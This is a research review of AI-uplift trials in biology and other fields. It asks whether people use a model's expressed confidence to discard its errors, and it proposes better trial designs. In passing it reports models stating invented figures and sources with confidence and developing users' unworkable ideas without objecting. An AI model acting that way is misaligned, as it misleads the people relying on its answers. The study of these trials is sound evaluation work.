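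The literature they cite supports the pattern better than the cause. One of the two works they cite for novices' underreliance is about training models to follow instructions. The other, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is a review that pooled more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses occurred where the AI was stronger than the person.

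The same three researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did most of the work for this analysis, including choosing the studies and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, the two analyses found similar patterns in almost entirely different studies, so the shortfall in Zhang's trial looks fairly ordinary, though neither average shows why people fall short.

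### Misleading answers and hourly pay

Zhang and co-authors claim that plausible but wrong answers often deter people more than refusals do, because a refusal is easy to recognise while a misleading answer wastes the user's time and raises their confidence. They present this as something they observed, but the trial had no condition in which a model deliberately gave wrong answers, so it couldn't compare the two. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, is more cautious in its summary of the trial, writing that such answers "may be more effective".

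The idea of deterring novices with misleading answers depends on how often they catch wrong answers, which the published analysis does not report. If the 83.1% who reported checking usually found the errors, misleading answers would deter few of them. If they mostly checked correct answers and accepted the rest, the idea might work, but it would also mislead students and scientists who asked for legitimate reasons.

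How much people checked may also have depended on what they stood to gain. The researchers paid $28 an hour for the written tests and $50 an hour for the coding tasks, and most people taking the written tests were staff who got no bonus for good results. The researchers give this as a reason participants had little to gain from cheating. Participants also had little to gain from questioning an answer that looked finished, although they were paid hourly and so lost no money by checking more. People would probably check more if they needed the answer to be right, and might check less if they were in a hurry.

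## What novice laboratory trials recorded

Someone who acts on a wrong answer in a laboratory often finds out, because the cells die or the experiment produces nothing. Tests taken at a computer, like those in Zhang's trial, don't give this feedback. Novices with models made large gains in that trial but often scored below the models alone. People in a laboratory can catch a model's errors from failed experiments however confident the model sounds, so it is harder to tell from a laboratory trial's results whether they paid attention to its confidence.

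### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they could attempt each task as often as time allowed.

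The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which together stand in for building a virus but use low-risk materials. Four people in the model arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) did so. The success rates for each task below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The numbers of attempts come from the paper.

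| Task | Success, internet | Success, models | Median attempts to succeed, internet | Median attempts to succeed, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, although growing cells came close (P = 0.059).

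So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison is fragile. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts were lower, at 12% and 27%, but still too high. At the internet arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

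The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that participants were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI models as without. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to AI models could therefore have moderately lowered the chance of success or raised it a lot. Participants with access were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI models helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

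The participants used much the same mid-2025 models as participants in Zhang's trial, and GPT-5 became available only partway through, so the results may not apply to newer models.

### Training, chats and falling confidence

Before random assignment, all participants spent four hours learning to use language models. The training included exercises on dealing with hallucinations, the false statements that a model generates. Because both arms received the training, it can't explain a difference between them. It may have made participants warier of errors than ordinary novices are, but the paper doesn't report whether they applied the training.

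Participants could switch between models or use several at once, so they could have checked one model's answers against another's. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated, Gemini for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. These totals don't show whether anyone asked two models the same question.

The researchers stored the chats. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 60,000 over the whole trial. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one researcher's lessons from the trial. One open question he lists for future trials is how to search hundreds of pages of text for places where models gave wrong advice.

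The published analysis of the chats includes counts of prompts, uploaded images and tokens, but nothing on hedges, repeated questions or dropped answers in either the main text or the appendix. The paper's account of its analysis plan also omits them. The planned outcomes were whether participants completed the tasks and how long they took.

Surveys showed that between week 2 and week 8, people in the model arm became less convinced that the models helped them, while people in the internet arm, who couldn't use models, became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single model.

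Participants who lose trust in a model may start discarding more of its answers, but a survey about its overall helpfulness doesn't show which answers they discarded. They may also have lost trust because their experiments failed, even if they never noticed the model expressing uncertainty.

### Faster requests, but not better ones

The clearest sign that participants failed to discard model errors comes from the DNA task. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with models submitted their first request sooner than those without, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The researchers report that models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and connect these errors to the lack of improvement.

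Their explanation is plausible. If participants had caught most of the models' errors before submitting a request, an earlier first request should usually have led to an earlier correct one. Instead, the models seem to have helped people decide sooner but not more reliably.

The requests can't show whether a model had warned the participant. A participant could have submitted a wrong request after any of these exchanges:

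| What happened before the wrong request | Did the participant ignore a hedge? |
|---|---|
| The model named the wrong item without hedging, and the participant accepted it | No, there was none |
| The model named the wrong item with a hedge, and the participant accepted it | Yes |
| The model hedged, and the participant dropped its answer but found another wrong item online | No, they acted on it |
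| The model named the right item, but the participant chose the wrong one from the inventory | No |

Only the second row shows a failure to use a confidence signal. In the third, confidence was used to filter answers, but the fallback was poor. The fourth doesn't involve a model error. Telling these cases apart requires matching the chat before each request to the items on the form. The researchers had the chats and the forms, but the paper reports only when people made requests and whether the materials were correct.

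The requests also don't show when participants caught a model's error. If a participant rejects a wrong suggestion and requests the right item, the form shows only a correct request. So even a count of all the wrong items would not show what share of the models' errors people caught. Comparing the arms doesn't help much, because people in the internet arm, who had no model, also made wrong requests.

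A participant who made a wrong request may not have believed the model's answer. Attempts were unlimited, so someone who noticed the hedge might have decided that trying the suggestion was quicker than researching it.

### Whether novices can recognise a wrong answer

The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, while experts can judge a model's output and ask better follow-up questions. This seems plausible for the DNA task, since a wrong sequence looks much like a right one to a newcomer. If so, the model's hedges matter more to novices than to experts, because people who can't check the content have few other ways to judge it.

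If this explanation is right, participants who knew more biology should have gained more from the models. The researchers could test this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the models' effect on the odds of success was multiplied by 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.36), so the models may have helped experienced people less, or the difference may be due to chance. The test is weak because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so it compares novices with slightly more experienced novices, and because the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for this task. There is no comparable laboratory trial with experts, and METR wants researchers to start piloting designs for one.

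The researchers also cite the fall in the model arm's confidence as consistent with their explanation, but it fits at least as well with participants noticing errors. A participant who could never tell that an answer was wrong would have less reason to think worse of the model. Participants may have missed an error when they read the answer, then realised after a failed experiment that something was wrong with it.

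Another explanation the researchers offer is that people didn't get the best answers out of the models. For example, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photo. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, making the same point about chatbots and patients. METR says a trial like this one measures the combined effect of what the model can do and how well participants can use it. Using a model well includes noticing when it hedges, but also asking clear questions and knowing to send a photo.

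Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and the result. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link, or even a large benefit from heavier use. For each standard deviation of extra use, measured in tokens per session, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Starting from the model arm's 69% success rate, this corresponds to a rate of about 75% for the heavier user, with a plausible range of 61% to 86%.

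Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence about filtering, because people use a model heavily for opposite reasons. A careful participant who asks again whenever the model hedges could use as many tokens as one who is stuck and follows one wrong suggestion after another.

### A button that wasn't there

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller pilot study that recorded a few of the errors. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task to get bacteria to make a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without passed all three days' checks. After those who had failed made a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three.

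The researchers acknowledge that ten participants are too few to establish uplift. They also had experts help participants who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt, and this may have gotten some participants past wrong answers that would otherwise have stopped them.

The observations are more useful for this question than the scores. While the researchers were developing the study, volunteers used an earlier version of ChatGPT that could also see and talk. It often gave wrong instructions for the laboratory's equipment, such as when it confidently told volunteers to press a red button on a device that had no red buttons. The researchers called this the "red-button" problem. It seemed to go away when they switched to o1, but participants then complained that the answers were too long and slowed them down.

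The model gave the advice about the button without hedging, so volunteers couldn't have used its confidence to filter out the error. They could catch it by checking the content, because they could see that the button didn't exist, and this took no knowledge of biology. But recognizing a wrong instruction isn't enough to work the machine. The researchers report that made-up details about equipment caused volunteers substantial confusion, as one would expect of people who have caught an error and have no good alternative.

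Observers in the room could notice this confusion as it happened, whereas a chat log might show only the instruction about the button, followed by a question about something else. The paper gives examples of wrong instructions but doesn't count them or report how often volunteers followed them, so it provides no rate at which volunteers caught the errors.

### When the experiment fails

A missing button reveals an error in the model's instructions before anyone acts on it. In a laboratory, people more often follow the advice and learn from the result. In the DNA task, participants could send samples for sequencing, get the results within 24 hours, and compare them with the intended design. A mismatch shows that the product is wrong, however confidently the model gave its instructions. This is a form of content checking in which the experiment is the outside source.

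When participants can retry a task, a trial's success rate can fail to show whether they used the model's confidence to discard its errors. For example, a model might give two participants the same wrong advice, with a hedge. One heeds the hedge, looks up the right method and succeeds at the first attempt. The other ignores it, fails, then looks up the right method and succeeds at the second attempt. Both count as successes, because the only difference is that the hedge saved the first participant one attempt.

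Participants who used the model's confidence to discard its errors might therefore need fewer attempts and less time. In the eight-week trial, participants with the model needed fewer attempts at the two most often completed tasks, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. But good advice also saves attempts, so these figures can't separate its effect from that of discarding errors.

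A novice also can't tell from a failed experiment which piece of advice was wrong, or whether any of it was, because novices make mistakes carrying out right advice. Suppose that a model's advice is right 80% of the time, that novices carry out right advice successfully half the time, and that wrong advice always fails. Out of 100 first attempts, 60 will fail, 20 because the advice was wrong and 40 because the novice carried out right advice badly. A novice who blames the model for every failure will therefore discard twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Dropping the advice after a failure helps only if the novice's fallback is right more than two-thirds of the time, which is the same break-even rule as for hedged answers.

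Feedback also fails to reveal some errors. The Los Alamos researchers judged each day's work mainly by whether the bacteria grew overnight, and tested for the protein only at the end. Two of the seven people who passed every daily check, one from each arm, made no detectable protein. Their bacteria had grown, which suggested that the work was going well, and the final test came too late for them to try again.

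## What trials with experts recorded

None of the trials described here reports how often experts used a model's confidence to discard its errors. Researchers in expert trials have counted errors in the finished work and collected complaints about overconfident models. An expert may recognise a model's error on reading it, while novices in a laboratory often learn of it only when an experiment fails. When an expert rejects a wrong answer, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model's doubt influenced the decision.

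### Dropping hedged answers without reading the hedges

The illustrative chatbot from earlier hedges on 28 of its 40 wrong answers and 12 of its 60 right ones. Suppose an expert ignores the hedges, uses their own knowledge to recognise and discard three quarters of the wrong answers, and keeps everything else.

| | Answers | Dropped by the expert | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 40 | 21 | 52.5% |
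| Not hedged | 60 | 9 | 15% |

The expert checked only the content of the answers, but dropped hedged answers 3.5 times as often as unhedged ones because hedges and errors tend to occur together. An analyst with the chat logs might wrongly conclude that the hedges guided the expert. The same pattern in a novice's log would be better evidence that the participant used hedges to filter answers, because a novice who recognises no errors and ignores hedges would drop nothing.

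In this example, the analyst could avoid the mistake by looking only at wrong answers, because the expert drops 75% of them with or without a hedge. This method fails if the errors a model hedges on are also the easiest for an expert to spot. A hedge may also prompt an expert to think harder about an answer and then recognise the error. This counts as filtering, but the log would look the same if the expert had recognised the error at once.

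Experts also choose what to ask, and they will probably use the model for the parts of a subject they don't know, where they are least able to check its answers. Even a biologist with a doctorate can be close to a novice at judging some of the replies.

### The GPT-4 trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial with 50 students and 50 biology experts who had doctorates and laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, and graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the writer had access to GPT-4.

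Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. One would expect experts to gain more if both groups dropped doubtful answers and experts had better replacements. But the experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get past its refusals. OpenAI warns against strong comparisons between the two groups.

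The training in this trial covered hallucinations and advised participants to ask for evidence and to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure. OpenAI doesn't report how often participants followed this advice or how often the model then expressed uncertainty. As in the eight-week laboratory trial, both arms received the training.

The researchers saved the participants' queries to the model and tracked the websites they visited. Participants with access to GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, and a small but significant fraction opened none. Those who opened none can't have checked the model's answers online, though they could still have rejected an answer from their own knowledge. Other participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, so they had no answers to filter.

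OpenAI's qualitative analysis covered ten responses from the experts with GPT-4 and ten from the students. It notes that experts asked more detailed questions and that the special version sometimes cited sources that didn't exist. It doesn't mention whether anyone noticed the false sources.

The researchers counted refusals, but the total depended heavily on the method. A search for set phrases found refusals in 3 expert conversations, while a GPT-4 classifier found refusals or technical errors in 17 expert responses. A count of hedges would probably vary at least as much, given that Sadi and colleagues at first disagreed over them.

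OpenAI contrasts its result with a study by Mouton and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, which concluded that language models at the time did not increase access to this kind of information. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan in teams over a longer period with public versions of two models. Plans made with the models scored about the same as plans made without them. Working in teams adds another way to catch an error, because a teammate may reject an answer that the person using the model believed.

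### A false claim that experts were inclined to believe

Expertise doesn't help much when the model's error matches what experts already think. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if a hypothetical organism were released. He knew of an unpublished report, unknown to the participants, that contradicted the usual view. Ten participants used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search for an hour, and two had only web search.

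Participants with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100, and those without it averaged 43.5. Only two people worked without the model, so the gap is almost no evidence of whether it helped or hurt. An old magazine article on a related subject, graded the same way, scored 36.

Esvelt found that the model most often misled participants with a false claim that the organism would be unable to grow, which led them to overlook several facts to the contrary. He writes that participants seemed largely to accept the model's first assertions. He doesn't say in the main text whether the model hedged the claim.

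The participants' training in the subject probably gave them little reason to object. According to Esvelt, the unpublished report's 43 authors all doubted at first that the organism could flourish, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. An expert who checks a model's answer against the consensus of their field will catch errors that contradict the consensus but accept those the consensus shares.

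Esvelt also questioned the models himself. He asked them for examples, further reasoning and reappraisals whether their statements were right or wrong, and tried not to reveal the answer. Sonnet's summary of its conversation with him scored 80.2. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored about 5 because it kept repeating that the organism could not survive, even when he repeatedly asked it to explain.

This suggests that biologists could have got much more out of Sonnet by challenging it. But unlike them, Esvelt knew the right answer, so he could tell which lines of questioning were worth pursuing. He also had only one conversation with each model, and Sonnet did the grading. Challenging a model does not always correct it, since Haiku kept its error through every challenge.

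### Counting fatal errors

Anthropic's trials with biologists come closer to counting uncaught errors. Anthropic describes them in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) covers a trial in which people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders scored the protocols and counted critical failures, out of a possible 18. A critical failure was a mistake that would by itself make the whole procedure fail.

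Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the average for those with only the internet, which puts the comparison group at about 0.34. They still made an average of 5.8 critical failures. Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that either a score more than twice the comparison group's or fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing capability.

The ratio was just below its threshold of 2. The model arm had ten people, according to a later card, so the ratio would have reached 2 if one of them had scored about 0.1 higher. Catching or missing a few errors could easily change a person's score by that much.

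Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a similar trial. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence, and they had 16 hours to write the protocol.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
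| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is slightly lower than in the original card. Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a comparison group of six who had only the internet. A secondary review gives the average scores as 0.64 and 0.37, but these don't appear in Anthropic's text. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the comparison group, read from the accompanying chart, so neither figure for that group is reliable.

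No participant with either model wrote a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. People with doctorates in biology missed these errors. But a fatal error in a protocol may not have come from the model, just as the wrong requests in the eight-week laboratory trial may not have. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, experts graded plans without knowing which arm they came from, which makes the scores fairer but doesn't identify where an error came from.

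The runs without a human give some idea of what the biologists contributed. If the biologists had kept all of the model's correct work and fixed some of its errors, they should have made fewer critical failures than the model alone. They averaged slightly more, and every protocol the model wrote alone scored at least as high as the median participant's. The biologists may have caught few errors, or caught some and introduced about as many. However, the model had extra tools when it worked alone, and five runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

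In a separate trial described in the same card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for catastrophic scenarios. Several of the errors started with the user. Graders noted cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it without objecting. Participants can't act on a warning they never get, and may well take the model's detailed help as a sign that the idea is sound.

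### Specialists against generalists

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a chemistry trial in which seven people with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group but gives no average scores for either group. The card also describes a trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. Every plan they produced had at least one critical gap, and Anthropic doesn't mention a group working without the model.

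Anthropic also compared specialists with generalists when both had the model, which is a more direct test of content checking. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and worked for 16 hours on a defensive problem in plant biology. If checking the model's content mattered a great deal, specialists in the disease should have done clearly better than generalists.

In one exercise with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a second exercise, in which two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart.

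In the second exercise, specialists noticed a trade-off between several parts of a design that the model had not flagged. This is the clearest form of content checking, because the model gave no sign of doubt and only someone who knew the field would see the problem. It seems to have raised the final score only a little, but with five or six teams per exercise, one strong team can change the result. The language-model experts may also have helped the generalists by knowing when to question a reply. Neither exercise had teams without the model, so they measure the value of expertise rather than uplift.

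### What experts said about the models' confidence

The system cards contain many comments on overconfidence, mostly from red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and reported that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps and seldom challenged a user's flawed assumptions.

Chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported that the model presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and that they could tell which only by recalculating them. If that is right, the model's wording, like the flat model's constant 75%, could not help them choose which quantities to discard, and those who rejected an invented number must have done so by checking it.

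The testers also noticed that the model's estimates changed when they asked again, and biologists reported the same across separate sessions. Differing answers may therefore have revealed that some estimates were guesses, even when the model's wording didn't show it. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers repeated a question, whether correct estimates changed less than wrong ones, or what anyone did after getting two different numbers.

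With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. This is the most direct statement about discarding errors in any of these cards, but Anthropic gives no counts and doesn't say how it identified the users who knew how to challenge the model. Those users probably also knew more biology, so they may have caught the errors from their own knowledge. Anthropic adds that the model readily revised its optimistic plans when challenged, but doesn't say whether it gave up sound plans just as readily.

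The model's response to criticism may also have changed quickly. Three months earlier, experts said Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors.

These experts' comments are good evidence that the model made overconfident errors, but they don't show how common those errors were. A tester who remembers one invented figure stated with confidence may not notice forty correct ones stated the same way. Testers were also looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic chose which of their remarks to summarise. To measure overconfidence, researchers would need to record how confident the model sounded about each claim before checking whether it was right, then compare confidence with accuracy across all the claims.

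Experts also can't report the errors they missed. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in a biologist's own field and 20 in a neighbouring one, and the biologist notices 15 of the first and 5 of the second. The model will seem three times as error-prone in the biologist's own field. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where the user knew least, and one warned that this might be partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field.

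The versions that experts tested may also express doubt differently from those the public uses. Anthropic's testers mostly used variants without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic writes that some of the overconfidence in Mythos 5.1 may be more pronounced in that variant. OpenAI found that its special version of GPT-4 wrote longer lists, gave more statistics and more readily cited sources, some of which were invented.

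### Not done and not reported

In the published designs, none of the trials had arms that differed in how the model expressed confidence. The reports don't include an analysis of hedges in the conversations, but researchers may have run one without reporting it.

| Trial | Conversations | Hedges and repeated questions | Errors in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Queries saved, 20 responses reviewed | No counts reported | Accuracy scored, sources of errors not reported |
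| Esvelt, Sonnet 3.5 | Transcripts in appendices | No counts in the main text | One false claim linked to participants' answers, but not counted |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Not reported | Not reported | Critical failures counted, sources not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Not reported | Comments on confidence from separate testing | Critical failures counted, sources not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Not reported | Comments on confidence and changing estimates | Types of error described, but not counted |

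Esvelt's study, among the smallest, comes closest to tracing an error from the model into people's answers. OpenAI would be best placed to reexamine its data if it still has the queries and the model's replies, because it also has a blind accuracy score for every answer.

All of these trials ended in written work. A literature review from mid-2026 found 11 uplift trials in biology but none with experts in a laboratory, though its search was not systematic. The expert trials in Anthropic's June and September cards also ended in written plans. A laboratory trial would show whether experts catch the critical failures in their protocols at the bench. It would also make it harder to tell whether they used the model's confidence to discard its errors, because experts are better than novices at working out from a failed experiment which advice was wrong, however confident the model had sounded.

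## How a trial could measure filtering

Researchers who stored participants' chats, as in the eight-week laboratory trial, already have much of the data they need to count how often people discarded a model's errors. They could use that count to see whether people kept fewer of the claims that the model hedged. To test whether the hedges were the reason, they would need a new experiment in which they control which of the model's expressions of doubt participants see.

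### One claim at a time

Individual claims are a better unit to count than whole replies, because people often use one part of a reply and discard the rest. A claim is a single statement that can be right or wrong, such as "the bridge opened in 1932". For each claim that matters to the task, the researchers record whether it carried a confidence signal, whether it was right, and whether it reached the participant's final answer.

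All three take judgement, and Sadi and colleagues found hedges particularly hard to classify. The people who judge whether a claim is right shouldn't see the hedge or the participant's final answer, since either could sway them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends similar precautions for grading participants' work, along with a minimum level of agreement between graders. Researchers also need browsing records as well as chats, because a participant may have found a claim on a website, or left one out because they never read that far.

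In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims and hedges as often as the illustrative chatbot from earlier.

| Claims | Number | Share that participants kept | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no hedge | 480 | 80% | 384 |
| Right, hedged | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| Wrong, no hedge | 120 | 70% | 84 |
| Wrong, hedged | 280 | 30% | 84 |

Participants kept hedged claims less often than unhedged ones, by 40 percentage points for wrong claims and 20 points for right ones. If the hedges caused both differences, then without them participants would have kept 480 right claims and 280 wrong ones, so 63% of what they kept would have been right. With the hedges, they kept 456 right claims and 168 wrong ones, so 73% were right. The researchers could also use these rates for the share of hedges that people heed in the earlier accuracy formula, but they would still have to measure how well the fallback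 works.

But models often hedge on questions that people would doubt anyway. Suppose participants never read the hedges, and keep 80% of wrong claims that sound ordinary and 20% of those that sound odd. If five in six of the unhedged wrong claims sound ordinary, but only one in six of the hedged ones do, participants will keep 70% of the unhedged wrong claims and 30% of the hedged ones, as in the table. The researchers could delete the hedges, ask other people how odd each claim sounds, and compare hedged claims only with unhedged claims that have similar ratings. That would control for oddness but not for every other reason people might doubt a claim.

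Even so, counting the wrong claims in final answers would be useful. Under the guidelines, researchers should list in advance the ways a trial could go wrong, including the spread of a model's errors into people's work, and say how they would detect each one. The count would detect that spread directly.

### What two trials counted

Bean and colleagues did part of this count in their medical trial. Of the conditions that chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants finally listed. If every listed condition came from the chatbot, participants kept correct conditions about 1.2 times as often as incorrect ones. In the invented table, participants kept 76% of right claims and 42% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. Coding whether the chatbot sounded unsure about each condition would complete the count.

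In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recorded more of what people did with a model's output. They followed 16 experienced software developers through 246 real tasks and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed.

To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, using 27 categories of activity such as reading the AI's output or testing code. Usage data from Cursor, the code editor most of the developers used, showed that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. After rejecting a suggestion, they sometimes tried a different prompt and sometimes gave up on the AI and undid its changes. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output on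 tasks where they could use it.

An acceptance rate of 44% could come from developers who were good at spotting bad code or from developers who rejected a lot of good code. The researchers didn't report how many of the rejected suggestions would have worked, or whether the AI had expressed doubt about them. Their recordings do show behavior that a chat log doesn't record, such as reading a suggestion closely or looking something up before deciding.

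The trial also gives a reason not to rely on asking participants afterwards. The developers estimated that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but it had lengthened them by 19%. People who misjudge a tool's effect on their working time by that much may not be able to say how often its expressions of uncertainty changed their minds.

Labelling by hand is slow, and the 143 hours covered only 29% of the developers' working time. A language model could label the chats first, as one did for participants' written reflections in Zhang's trial, with people checking a sample of its labels. The labelling model might miss the same errors as the model that gave the answers, so the sample should include claims it marked as right.

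### Four arms

Researchers could measure the effect of confidence signals by randomly assigning participants to four arms. The internet arm has no model. The other three have a model that gives the same answers to the same questions, and only the confidence shown beside each answer differs. The plain arm sees no confidence values, the informative arm sees the model's actual values, and the shuffled arm sees those same values randomly reassigned among the answers.

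The simplest way to keep accuracy the same in the three model arms is to store the model's answers before the trial. This also keeps updates to the model during the trial from affecting the answers participants see. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing more requests after an unannounced update, and an update could also change how often a model hedges.

A trial needs to match more than the number of errors across its arms. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI was right on six of ten puzzles in every condition. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers shown with written explanations, and a different model, DCNet, supplied those shown with probabilities, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's. In their LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers, so that experiment is the closest existing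 comparison of a plain arm with an informative one, although it had no shuffled arm.

The illustrative chatbot normally hedges on 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Shuffling its 40 hedges among its answers would put them on 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones on average.

| Arm | Score if people ignore hedges (fallback works 30% of the time) | Score if people heed every hedge (fallback works 30% of the time) | Score if people heed every hedge (fallback works 80% of the time) |
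|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Informative | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Shuffled | 60 | 48 | 68 |

The gap between the plain arm and the internet arm is the effect of having a model that shows no doubt. An ordinary trial of the same model would measure the total effect, which is the gap between the informative arm and the internet arm.

Comparing the informative arm with the plain arm gives the net benefit of showing people the model's confidence. With the weaker fallback, the benefit is zero even if everyone takes every hedge into account, because 30% is the break-even rate.

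If people heed the hedges, the informative arm scores 12 points higher than the shuffled arm, because people discard only 12 right answers in the informative arm and 24 in the shuffled arm. In both arms they replace 40 answers using the same fallback, so the fallback adds the same amount to both scores, however good it is. If people ignore the hedges, the two arms score the same.

The shuffled arm also separates the information in the model's confidence from general caution. Suppose that any sign of doubt makes participants check every answer online, which raises their score by 8 points. The informative arm would then beat the plain arm by 8 points even if nobody noticed which answers the model doubted. The shuffled arm would also beat the plain arm by 8 points, and its equal score with the informative arm would show that the benefit came from caution alone.

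Poelitz and colleagues accidentally came close to running a shuffled arm when they placed hedges according to their model's uncertainty, which had almost no relation to whether a move was right.

### Complications in the shuffled arm

The 12-point gap depends on the fallback working equally well on every question. In the earlier case where searching works for half of all questions but only a quarter of the hedged ones, the informative arm scores 58 and the shuffled arm 56, a gap of only 2 points, even though participants still drop every hedged answer. The researchers should therefore record which answers participants drop as well as how many they get right.

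Participants may also learn that the shuffled confidence doesn't predict whether the AI is right and start ignoring it, much as trivia players learned which AI teammates to trust. Researchers can prevent this in a short computer task by not telling people whether they were right until the end, but they can't in a laboratory, where participants see their experiments fail. Comparing participants' behaviour on early and later questions would show whether it changed.

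Showing participants false confidence values deceives them, so the guidelines require an ethics board's approval, and researchers must explain the deception afterwards. This is another reason to use harmless tasks, so that nobody leaves with a wrong answer they might act on.

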